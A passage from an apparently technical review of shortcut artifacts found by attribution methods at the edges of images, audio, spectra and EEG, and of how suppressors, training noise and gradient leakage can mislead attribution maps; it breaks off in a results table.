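2. Shrink the maps to a common size, here 20 by 20.

3. Link each map to its nearest neighbours, with wᵢⱼ = 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. Form the matrix L = D − W, where W contains the links and D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map.

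4. Compute the eigenvalues of L and sort them from smallest to largest. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so one looks for several values close to zero followed by a jump.

A person then looks at a few maps from each group. The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps fell into four groups. In one, the relevance was on horses and riders, and in another it was on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it was centred on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The deep network's horse maps formed a single group.

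The deep network also relied on a border artifact, in the aeroplane class. The researchers had padded each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels at its edge. In aeroplane pictures this mostly produced smooth blue strips, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers missed the strips when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and found them only after the eigenvalues suggested several distinct groups of aeroplane heatmaps. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

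### Skin classifiers that work with the lesion hidden

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, showed that something outside the lesion predicts the diagnosis of skin cancer, but it was much harder to identify than the artifacts in the horse and aeroplane cases. They trained a network to separate malignant from benign lesions while hiding more and more of each picture, in both training and testing. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then covered it with a black rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to cover about 70% of the picture.

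They trained on 2,594 pictures from the ISIC Archive in the new-source test and used 872 pictures from a teaching collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, as test data. For the same-source test they split the ISIC pictures. A year later, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment after replacing everything around the lesion with the average training image, again in both training and testing. The table gives the AUC:

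| What is visible | Same-source test | New-source test | Same-source, averaged background | New-source, averaged background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.771 |
| Outline of the lesion | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.690 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 | 0.672 |
| Rectangle over about 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 | 0.641 |

The network still reached 0.711 with 70% of the picture hidden. Bissoto and colleagues compare this with 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists who assessed 100 pictures from the ISIC Archive. The comparison is loose, because the dermatologists saw different pictures and had no chance to learn patterns specific to the collection. The network that received only black images is a better check, and it scored exactly 0.5.

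The rectangles did not remove all information about the lesion. They were centred on it, and the researchers used larger ones for lesions that the standard size couldn't cover, so the network could still learn something about position and size. The last two columns help to measure this effect. When the surroundings are averaged, little besides the rectangle's size and position should differ between pictures, yet the network still scored 0.670 on the same-source test with the smaller rectangles. With real surroundings, it scored 0.771. So the skin and any artifacts around the lesion help to predict the label, but they don't account for all the predictive information that remained after the lesion was covered.

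Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020) objected in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* that rectangles destroy the lesion's shape, which matters for diagnosis. They tried masks that preserve the shape and found no advantage over images without clinically meaningful information. This is consistent with the table, where leaving the outline visible gave 0.773 on the same-source test, hardly more than the 0.771 with a rectangle.

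To find the source of the signal, Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven kinds of artifact by hand in every picture: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. None had more than a modest correlation with the diagnosis. The network may combine several weak cues, but the researchers thought the main cause was more likely something people can't see, such as slight differences in equipment or procedure. Attribution didn't show which explanation was right, because one method failed on their complicated network and Grad-CAM's maps were too coarse.

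For unmasked lesions, averaging the background lowered the AUC on a new source from 0.835 to 0.771, although removing misleading cues might be expected to raise it. Part of the reason may be that the Atlas has no hand-drawn lesion outlines, so software had to estimate them, and where the estimates were wrong, averaging would replace parts of the lesion too. The skin around a lesion may also contain legitimate information.

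The researchers built what they call a trap set by sorting the pictures so that the links between artifacts and diagnosis were strong in training and reversed in testing. On this set, averaging the background raised ResNet18's AUC from 0.447 to 0.624. On the Atlas, an ordinary new collection where they had not reversed the links, the same change lowered the AUC from 0.722 to 0.705.

### A ruler in the corner

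In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) trained a network to recognise melanoma in HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin pictures. Many of the pictures show a measuring ruler in the upper right corner, and Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM, consistently gave the ruler high scores.

This was a practical problem because the method uses attribution to locate the lesion without anyone drawing its outline. It combines maps from Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients, treats the high-scoring area as the lesion, and repaints everything else with synthetic skin of various tones. A high-scoring ruler could therefore be treated as part of the lesion. To prevent this, the method sets the scores to zero in the top-right corner of both maps, an area spanning 30% of the height and 40% of the width, or 12% of the picture.

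They blanked that corner in the maps but not in the images. This makes the lesion mask more accurate, but it is not input pruning because the classifier can still use the ruler. The repainting in the next step can cover a ruler, but the network also trains on the original images, where the ruler is still visible.

It is also uncertain how much the classifier relied on the ruler. Attia and Mukherjee explain the high scores by Grad-CAM++'s strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. If they are right, the scores are partly a product of the attribution method. They found that 52% of 3,000 training images had more than 40% of their total attribution in the border. Whether that is unusual depends on the border's width. A margin of 11% of the picture's width on each side covers about 40% of a square image, so evenly spread attribution would put about 40% there.

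The results of retraining depend on the test:

- On the same-source test, average accuracy over five training runs was 82.7% for the ordinary network and 83.6% for the one trained with repainted pictures.
- On the same test lesions with synthetic backgrounds, the averages were 74.5% and 81.5%.
- On a new-source test of 100 pictures of darker skin, single runs scored 64% and 66%, a difference of two pictures.

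The clear gain is on synthetic backgrounds made much like the repainted training pictures. The gain also can't be attributed to removing rulers alone, because repainting changes the surrounding skin, dark corners and rulers together. Random backgrounds worked as well as realistic skin tones (81.6% and 81.0% on the synthetic test). An earlier version of the method, which filled the background with a single colour, scored 78.7% on the same-source test but only 56.4% on synthetic backgrounds. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that the flat fill had given the network a new shortcut.

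## What artifacts have been found at the ends of recordings and spectra?

Recordings and spectra also have edges, such as the first and last moments of a clip, the lowest frequencies or masses, and the outermost electrodes on a scalp. The best evidence of artifacts at these edges comes from speech, where researchers have located them, edited them and retrained classifiers without them.

### The opening of a replayed voice

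Some security systems identify people by voice. One way to fool them is a replay attack, in which the attacker plays back a recording of the right person. ASVspoof, a series of public challenges, provides genuine and fake clips for training classifiers to detect such attacks. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the percentage of fake clips the classifier accepts when its threshold is set so that it rejects the same percentage of genuine clips. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better.

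*A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Chettri and Sturm, 2018) found that genuine clips in the 2017 collection began with frames of pure zeros, which the replayed clips lacked. Chettri and Sturm could fool classifiers with this cue. The organisers then released a corrected version of the collection. *Analysing the Predictions of a CNN-Based Replay Spoofing Detection System* (Chettri, Mishra and colleagues) used attribution to examine a convolutional network trained on the corrected version.

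Their method, SLIME, is a form of occlusion that hides several segments at once. They divided each four-second input into ten segments of 400 milliseconds, made 2,000 copies with random segments set to zero, and recorded the network's output for each copy. They fitted a linear model that predicts the output based on which segments are present, and used each segment's weight as its attribution.

The network correctly and confidently classified 1,504 training clips as replayed. Of the ten segments in each clip, the first had the largest weight in 1,208 clips and the last in the other 296. The last segment may matter partly because software repeated clips shorter than four seconds until they filled the input, so sounds from the beginning could appear again at the end.

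For genuine clips, the ninth segment most often had the highest weight, but the weights were small. In three confidently classified genuine clips, no segment had a weight above about 0.04, while in three replayed clips, the first segment had weights between 0.34 and 0.51. The network seems to have relied on signs of replay at the edges and classified clips without them as genuine.

To test this, Chettri and colleagues took every replayed clip that the network had caught and replaced its first and last 400 milliseconds with the opening of a genuine clip. The equal error rate on the evaluation set rose from 10.6% to 29.8%. They also cut the start off replayed clips that the network had missed, so that speech began sooner, and the rate fell to 7.8%. A working system could not make this improvement, because someone would have to know which clips were fake before cutting them.

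The evaluation set contains different speakers from the training set, but it has the same artifacts, so this is still a same-source test.

### Which sound was the network using?

Attribution had identified a stretch of time, which contained several unusual sounds. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, inspected all the training clips by ear and eye and counted them:

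| Sound at the start of the clip | Genuine training clips | Replayed training clips |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 36% | 2% |
| More than 10 milliseconds of pure zeros | 19% | 0% |
| Telephone dialling tone | 0% | 46% |

Speech also began within the first 300 milliseconds in 69% of the replayed clips, while 60% of the genuine ones had noise, music or silence there. The dialling tones came from how the organisers made the collection. They joined several genuine recordings with a tone between them, replayed the whole sequence, and used the tones to find where to cut it apart.

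Removing the tones made almost no difference, even though they look like the obvious shortcut. When Chettri and colleagues cut the first 250 milliseconds from replayed clips containing a tone, no more than 2.2% of the clips changed class for any of five classifiers. They suggest that other traces of replaying were enough to identify these clips. The cut may also have moved speech to the start, which is itself typical of replayed clips in this collection.

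Clicks mattered more. Cutting the first 100 milliseconds from genuine evaluation clips that contained a click made one network, CNN1, reject 23% of those it had previously accepted. Removing everything before and after the speech had an even larger effect, increasing the five classifiers' rejection rates for genuine clips by 22 to 40 percentage points.

They then retrained the classifiers on speech alone. To see whether the retrained versions still responded to clicks, they trimmed the test clips and pasted a click onto the start of each. The table gives equal error rates on the evaluation set. The frame-by-frame network is a sixth classifier that judges each short slice of sound separately.

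| Classifier | Original, untouched clips | Original, trimmed clips with a click | Retrained, trimmed clips | Retrained, trimmed clips with a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1 | 10.7% | 36.2% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| CNN2 | 13.4% | 22.6% | 14.8% | 21.0% |
| Gaussian mixture | 13.7% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 19.7% |
| Cosine distance | 14.8% | 18.1% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
| Support vector machine | 15.6% | 18.8% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
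| Frame-by-frame network | 29.0% | 31.5% | 15.9% | 17.9% |

Five of the six classifiers did worse on the same-source test after input pruning, as expected if they had relied on a shortcut. Most became much harder to fool with a click, although CNN2 improved only slightly. The sixth classifier, the frame-by-frame network, had almost half its previous error on the evaluation set, though its error on the smaller development set rose slightly, from 11.6% to 12.9%. Frames without speech were apparently misleading it on the evaluation set, so pruning can improve same-source results even in a collection where it usually worsens them.

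### Silence around synthetic speech

One part of the 2019 ASVspoof collection contains computer-generated and computer-altered speech instead of replayed recordings. While training classifiers, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that the genuine clips in this part had much longer silences at the start and end than the fake ones. They found this by measuring the silences, without using attribution. Developers of speech synthesis systems usually trim silence from their training recordings, so the systems produce speech that starts and stops abruptly.

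A small network that received only the length of each clip's opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1%, far better than guessing. To find out whether ordinary classifiers used this artifact, Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads a recording in sequence, on untrimmed clips. Its error on the evaluation set was 7.4%, and it rose to 35.3% when they trimmed the silence from only the test clips.

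Retraining on trimmed clips gave the following equal error rates. The development set uses the same synthesis methods as the training set, while the evaluation set uses mostly new ones.

| Network | Familiar methods, with silence | Familiar methods, trimmed | Mostly new methods, with silence | Mostly new methods, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7.1% | 8.8% | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7.5% | 26.3% |
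| LSTM | 0.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 27.3% |

The networks did fairly well without the silence on familiar methods, but they depended on it for most of their success with new ones. This is partly because silence is a better clue in the evaluation set, where its length alone gives 15.1% error, compared with 31.1% in the development set. But the last column also suggests that the networks had learned little about synthetic speech in general and only appeared to generalise because of the silence.

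The networks did almost as badly, with error rates between 19% and 25%, when they were given a random 2.4-second slice of each clip instead of the whole clip. This fits the same explanation, because a slice often misses the silence at the ends, though it also contains less speech. Adding the length of the silence as an extra input did not improve the networks, presumably because it could already be inferred from the recording.

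Some of the increase in error may come from losing legitimate evidence. Müller and colleagues point out that silence in a real recording contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesis system may fail to imitate. A classifier can reasonably use those, but not the length of the silence, which depends on how someone trimmed the clips. Removing the silence removes both kinds of evidence, so it cannot separate their effects.

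### Later tests on other recordings

Müller and colleagues also submitted scores for the 2021 challenge collections. Trimming the training clips raised the error of RawNet2, one of the organisers' baseline networks, from 6.3% to 20.8% on one collection and from 10.4% to 27.4% on the other. Silence length was informative in those collections too, so these results provide little evidence about data without the artifact. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) found that synthetic speech generally contains a smaller proportion of silence than genuine speech, but the difference was clearest in the 2019 collection. In the FAD collection, speech synthesised by Tacotron2 had about the same proportion of silence as genuine speech.

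Elabid and Arar (2026) ran a new-source test in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* They trained a small classifier on the output of each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a speech network pretrained on a large set of recordings, which they kept fixed. The training data were the 2019 clips, with or without the silence at the ends. The new source was In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures.

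On the same-source test, trimming both training and test clips raised the error at every layer. Trimming only the test clips raised it by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, so the silence shortcut also affects classifiers built on a modern pretrained network. The effect varied with the method used to make the fake. The error rose by roughly 17 to 24 points for one method and fell slightly for another.

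The results on In-the-Wild depended on the layer. At layers 6, 8 and 9, training on trimmed clips lowered the error even when the new recordings were not trimmed. At layers 3 to 5, trimming the new recordings lowered the error only if the classifier had also been trained on trimmed clips. Input pruning reduced accuracy on the same-source test at every layer but improved accuracy on a new source at some layers, as in the invented example of the laboratory with two machines.

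Elabid and Arar cite a possible reason from Xiao and colleagues, who studied two other pretrained speech networks. On one measure, the contrast between silence and speech accounted for 13% to 14% of the difference between fake and genuine clips in the 2019 evaluation set, but only 0.3% to 0.5% on In-the-Wild. Silence would therefore be of little help on In-the-Wild to a classifier trained to use it.

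The trimming method also matters. Elabid and Arar's main experiments removed sound at the ends that was more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest part of the clip. Stricter thresholds remove more of the remaining silence but may also remove quiet speech. Padding trimmed clips with zeros to a fixed length also changes WavLM's output for the speech. At layer 4, padding changed the output by an average of 31% for untrimmed clips and 44% for trimmed ones. Padding after trimming could therefore give the classifier information about length again. Elabid and Arar avoided this by processing each clip at its own length.

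### Music below the range of hearing

GTZAN is a widely used collection of short music clips sorted into ten genres. In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016) investigated why one family of classifiers did so well on it. They replaced the usual final stage with a decision tree so that they could see which features it used. They found that the tree used features describing sound below 20 hertz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing. When they altered that part of the spectrum, the classifiers labelled fewer clips correctly.

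The people who labelled the clips could not have based the genres on sounds they couldn't hear, so the link probably came from differences in how the tracks were recorded or processed, although some styles of production may also leave more energy at very low frequencies. Chettri and colleagues cite later work from the same line of research as a precedent for their findings in speech. In both cases, researchers changed the suspect part of the signal and checked how the output changed. The music experiment shows that the classifiers used the inaudible band, but the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how well they would recognise genres in another collection if retrained without it.

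### Noise in the ovarian cancer spectra

In 2002, Emanuel Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a computer could identify ovarian cancer almost perfectly from a drop of blood serum. They used a mass spectrometer, which measures how many charged molecules a sample contains at each ratio of mass to charge. They publicly released spectra from this and later experiments.

In *A data review and re-assessment of ovarian cancer serum proteomic profiling*, Sorace and Zhan (2003) could separate ovarian cancer patients from healthy people with standard statistical methods, using values at the extreme low-mass end of the spectrum. Readings there are mostly noise and are far too low in mass to come from proteins. Sorace and Zhan concluded that the difference between the two groups came from the experiment rather than the disease.

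Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) reached a similar conclusion in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, which compares three experiments by the original group. In one experiment, noise regions alone distinguished cancer from normal samples, which suggests that the laboratory had processed the two groups differently. When they took the routine step of subtracting the slowly varying background from the spectra, they could no longer reproduce the published results for two of the experiments. Features that worked well in one experiment also failed in the others, a comparison that is close to testing on data from a new source.

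Input pruning would probably not have solved the problem here. If the laboratory handled the two groups differently, the difference could affect peaks anywhere in the spectrum, so removing the low-mass end would hide the clearest sign of the fault, possibly without correcting it. The noise region is more useful as a check. A classifier trained only on that region should do no better than guessing, and if it does better, the whole collection is suspect.

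### Eye and muscle activity in EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The electrodes also pick up signals from eye movements, blinks and muscle tension, which can be much stronger than signals from the brain. These signals are most noticeable near the eyes, jaw and neck, so they tend to appear at the outer electrodes. Many EEG studies use motor imagery, where people imagine moving a hand or foot and researchers train a classifier to identify which one.

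Sturm, Bach and colleagues (2016) were the first to apply layer-wise relevance propagation to EEG, in *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification*. When their small network was right and confident, the relevance was concentrated over the areas of the brain that control movement. When it was wrong or unsure, relevance also appeared at the front and back of the head. They suggested that this might reflect eye movements and visual activity, but did not remove those signals to check. They had filtered the recordings to 9–13 hertz, which would remove much of the slower signal from the eyes, so the frontal relevance may have another source.

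Eye signals aren't always artifacts. In *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models for EEG-based brain computer interfaces*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that networks used blinks in two tasks. In one, volunteers watched a screen to see whether a computer had guessed the right letter. The network associated blinks with correct guesses, perhaps because people relaxed and blinked after seeing them. Cui and colleagues recommend removing these blinks because the aim was to detect the brain's response to an error.

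The other task was to detect drowsiness in drivers. The network used rapid blinks and muscle tension, which are both signs of being awake. Thoroughly cleaning the eye signals lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points for one driver. Blinks are legitimate evidence if the purpose is to detect drowsiness by any available means, but they are a nuisance when studying what drowsiness does to the brain.

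### Who is right about F7 and F8?

*Unraveling motor imagery brain patterns using explainable artificial intelligence* (Pérez-Velasco, Marcos-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) examined EEGSym, a network that distinguishes imagined movements of the left and right hand. It found that EEGSym relied more on F7 and F8, electrodes on the left and right sides of the forehead, than on any other pair. The researchers approximated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, with a method based on integrated gradients. Across two datasets with 171 people, F7 and F8 received 34.3% of the total attribution, while C3 and C4, which lie over the brain's hand areas, received 18.1%.

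Pérez-Velasco and colleagues interpret the frontal signal as activity in the prefrontal cortex, where the brain plans movements. They note that it appeared early, mostly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the cue. That timing also fits eye movements, because people tend to begin moving their eyes towards something new within about 200 milliseconds. Electrodes F7 and F8 are well placed to record sideways glances, and the researchers took no specific step to remove eye signals when they prepared the recordings.

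They compared two sets of eight electrodes on people whose data the network had not seen. The set with F7 and F8 reached 86.5% on one collection and 88.7% on the other, and the set without them reached 84.5% and 88.4%. The sets also differed in other electrodes, so the small gain can't be attributed to F7 and F8 alone. The network did nearly as well without F7 and F8, but the comparison doesn't show what those two electrodes had been recording.

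In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) studied one of the same collections and suspected that it contained eye-movement artifacts. Its cues appeared on the left or right of a screen, so people may have looked toward the side of the hand they were about to move or imagine moving. The researchers fine-tuned LaBraM, a network pretrained on about 2,500 hours of EEG, and applied relevance propagation to the results. They first checked the method on heartbeat detection, a task with a known answer, and found that the relevance was concentrated at Iz, the electrode nearest the heart.

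In the hand task, only two of five fine-tuned copies worked well on new people, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) above 70%. The other three were close to 50%, which is chance. In those three, relevance was strongest at electrodes near the eyes, which Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues describe as a shortcut that failed to generalise. However, the test participants saw the same kind of cues, so a rule based on gaze direction should have worked for them too. Training error fell normally in all five copies, so the near-chance accuracy of those three on new people from the same collection is better evidence of overfitting than of a shortcut.

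The successful copies relied on electrodes farther back, near the temples. These electrodes are closer to brain areas associated with the face and eyes than to the hand areas, so the researchers suspected that even these copies used brain activity related to eye movements. When they removed ten electrodes around the temples and retrained the network 20 times, median balanced accuracy on held-out people from the same collection fell from 73.6% to 53.0%. With only those ten electrodes, average accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 66.4% with all 64.

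The ten electrodes clearly carried most of the useful information, but removing them cannot show where that information came from. It could have come from brain activity that controls the eyes, voltages from the eyes, or tension in the facial muscles. Some of the removed electrodes are also next to C3 and C4, so the network may have lost part of the hand signal. The researchers removed electrodes near the temples rather than the frontal ones that stood out in the unsuccessful copies, so their explanation of those copies remains untested.

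Both groups agree that frontal and outer electrodes help distinguish left from right in these recordings, but they disagree about the source of the signal. A direct test would record eye movements separately and repeat the task with a sound or a cue in the centre of the screen. If F7 and F8 helped because people were planning a movement, these electrodes should still help when people have no reason to look to one side.

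## When does high sensitivity to a noisy region mislead?

F7 and F8 could help a network even if, contrary to what both explanations assume, they carried no information about which hand a person was imagining. Blinks and eye movements spread across the scalp and contaminate the recordings at C3 and C4, so the network could use the frontal electrodes to estimate the contamination and subtract it. F7 and F8 would then get high attribution, and accuracy would fall without them. An input that helps in this way is called a suppressor. Suppressors are one of several reasons why a noisy region can get high attribution even when the classifier's decisions don't rely on an artifact.

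### Inputs that cancel noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used small examples to show how suppressors mislead people who read a linear model's weights as a list of what matters. Suppose the label s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and n is noise from a standard normal distribution. The classifier receives two inputs:

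x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The best rule computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s, so it is always right. The rule is equally sensitive to both inputs, with derivatives of 1 and −1, although x₂ is noise and alone predicts the label no better than chance. Scaling doesn't remove the problem, because the scaled sensitivities are 1.41 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Deleting x₂ because it is noise would leave only x₁, which gives the right answer just 84% of the time.

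Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general case, in which the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical. If c is the correlation and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, the best linear rule has

(weight on x₂) / (weight on x₁) = −c · σ₁/σ₂

In the illustration, where the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor gets as much weight as the informative input if the correlation between their noise is 0.8, and no weight if it is zero. So a noisy region can act as a suppressor only if it shares noise with the region that holds the signal. Drift that lifts a whole spectrum is shared in this way, and so is room light that falls on a whole photograph. Detector noise that is independent at each wavelength isn't shared, and neither is the noise in the invented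 traces.

Other attribution methods have the same problem. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, an earlier study on synthetic data with known answers, found that most of the methods it tested highlighted suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a proof that gradient-based scores and layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to the weights when the model is linear. Wilming and colleagues also showed that scoring inputs by hiding or shuffling them gives a suppressor a non-zero score. In the worked example, setting x₂ to zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 84%, and shuffling its values between examples lowers it to 76%.

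Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the example, the output is s, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Brain-imaging researchers use this correction, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*. But an input can covary with the output even if the model ignores it, so one needs both sensitivity and covariance. High sensitivity with almost no covariance suggests a suppressor, while the offset in the two-machine collection would score highly on both.

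The correction is harder to apply to deep networks, because the way an input matters can change from one example to the next. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The label is the sign of s₁ · s₂, and the inputs are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

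The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes the disturbance from both signals and multiplies them. The derivative of this product is s₂ for the first input, s₁ for the second and s₁ − s₂ for the third, the suppressor. If both signals have a standard deviation of 1, the root-mean-square sensitivity is 1 for each informative input and 1.41 for the suppressor. A sensitivity profile would therefore rank the suppressor first, even though it contains only noise.

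Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation to the model around one example, then measures how each input varies with that approximation's output across similar training examples. It brings the score of x₃ almost to zero. On XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of block shapes hidden in noise, it beat the other attribution methods when the label depended on a combination of shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes in correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters that don't use the model did as well or better. PatternLocal also needs enough training data near each example, and each position must mean the same thing across examples. Brain scans and spectra meet these conditions better than ordinary photographs do.

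### Inputs that never vary

A region can also light up because training never touched it. Suppose the first layer of a fully connected network multiplies input i by a weight Wⱼᵢ on the way to hidden unit j. During training, the derivative of the loss L with respect to that weight is

∂L/∂Wⱼᵢ = δⱼ · xᵢ

where δⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the total input of unit j. If xᵢ is zero in every training example, this product is always zero. The weight keeps the random value it had at the start, and that value passes into the sensitivity map. A black border or the zero padding after a short recording can therefore look noisy and important, although it has never influenced a prediction.

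Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, removes these leftovers only slowly. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, a weight that gets no gradient from the loss takes about 14,000 steps to halve. A constant input other than zero causes a similar problem, because the network can use it as a second bias term, and the loss is the same however the total is divided between the two. These problems affect convolutional networks less, because the rest of the image trains the same filters.

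Scaled sensitivity solves this problem because a constant input has a standard deviation of zero. Pruning such an input changes nothing on a test set from the same source. It can change results on a new source, though, because if a new device produces a nonzero value for that input, the unpruned model would multiply it by random weights.

### Maps that depend on the random start

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured how much of a gradient map comes from that randomness. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and validation accuracy ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each image, they computed the average gradient map μ and each pixel's standard deviation σ across the copies, and used ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ as the signal-to-noise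 ratio.

The ratio of what the copies shared to how much they differed averaged 0.59. Across three network designs and two datasets, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, so the differences were about twice as large as the shared part. At 0.59, the copies share only about a quarter of the total squared gradient in a single map.

More elaborate methods helped less than one might expect. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, the ratio was 0.70 for integrated gradients, 0.68 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from the last layer, did best at 2.36. Maps were noisier for deeper networks and much cleaner for linear models.

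The remedy is to average the maps of many copies, which improves the ratio by the square root of the number of copies, or about 5.5 times for 30 copies. To compute a profile, one should average the signed gradients over the copies for each image before squaring them and averaging over images. Squared gradients can't cancel, so averaging them over images or copies leaves the noise in.

Attribution maps can differ between copies of a network and still be right about each one. Woerl and colleagues thought part of the variation came from networks using different features of the same object. This is a problem for pruning, because the retrained network might not have used the region highlighted in the original network's map even if that region had been left in.

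### Gradients that light up where the signal could have been

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built each image from two blocks stacked in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a meaningless square pattern that was the same in every image. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy on test images, and setting the meaningless block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the networks' input gradients highlighted both blocks.

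Shah and colleagues propose feature leakage as the explanation, meaning that the gradient highlights a position because the signal appears there in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the gradient highlighted only the top block. They also proved a version of this result for a simplified dataset and an extremely wide network with one hidden layer. In that setting, the gradient can be equally large at every position where the signal might appear, and zero at positions that always contain only noise.

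This leakage is a serious problem for explaining one image, but less so for finding an edge artifact. If the signal never reaches the border, leakage can't explain high sensitivity there. A profile averages over many images, so it is supposed to show everywhere the signal can appear.

In a more worrying experiment, they retrained networks on small fractions of each image's pixels, either those with the largest gradients or those with the smallest. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, networks trained on the pixels with the smallest gradients were more accurate whenever the fraction was below 40%. The result didn't hold for a simpler network on photographs of house numbers, where the pixels with large gradients were more useful. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small worst-case changes to its inputs, also fixed the problem on all four datasets. After adversarial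 training, the gradients in the two-block images highlighted only the digit.

*ChaosMining* (2024), a benchmark for noisy data, reports more favourable results for plain gradients. Its images contain a small CIFAR-10 picture on a background of random noise or flowers, and its recordings have ten channels, only one of which contains a spoken command. A third set consists of numerical formulas with 100 irrelevant inputs. Plain gradients usually separated useful from irrelevant inputs better than integrated gradients and two other methods, and they required the least computation. Finding a whole picture within unrelated surroundings is easier than ranking the pixels of one photograph, which may explain why these results differ from Shah and colleagues'.

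Two details limit what the benchmark implies for artifacts. Its irrelevant inputs don't share noise with the useful ones, so they can't act as suppressors. All the methods also worked less well on models that predicted poorly, which are often the models people most want to diagnose.

### Testing attribution on models with known faults

The most direct test of attribution is to build both faulty and sound networks and check whether the attribution maps show which are faulty. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They added one of three artifacts, a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of a single class.

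To confirm that a network relied on the artifact, they added it to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, then counted how many switched to the class tied to the artifact. They called a network reliant if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every artifact and class. They trained five networks of each kind.

They compared maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, on which identical images score 1. They treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. There were three main measures:

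- Known-artifact detection compares a reliant network's map of an image containing the artifact with an ideal map that highlights only the artifact. High scores are good.
- Cause for concern compares the maps of reliant and normal networks on images without the artifact. High scores are bad, because someone who doesn't know about the artifact would see nothing unusual.
- False alarm compares the maps of the two kinds of network on images with the artifact. High scores are bad, because the normal network looks as if it relied on the artifact too.

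A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map directly with the ideal artifact map. The table gives the results for the tag, in the order hand, knee and dog. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network.

| Method | Known-artifact detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | Normal network against ideal artifact map |
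|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 |
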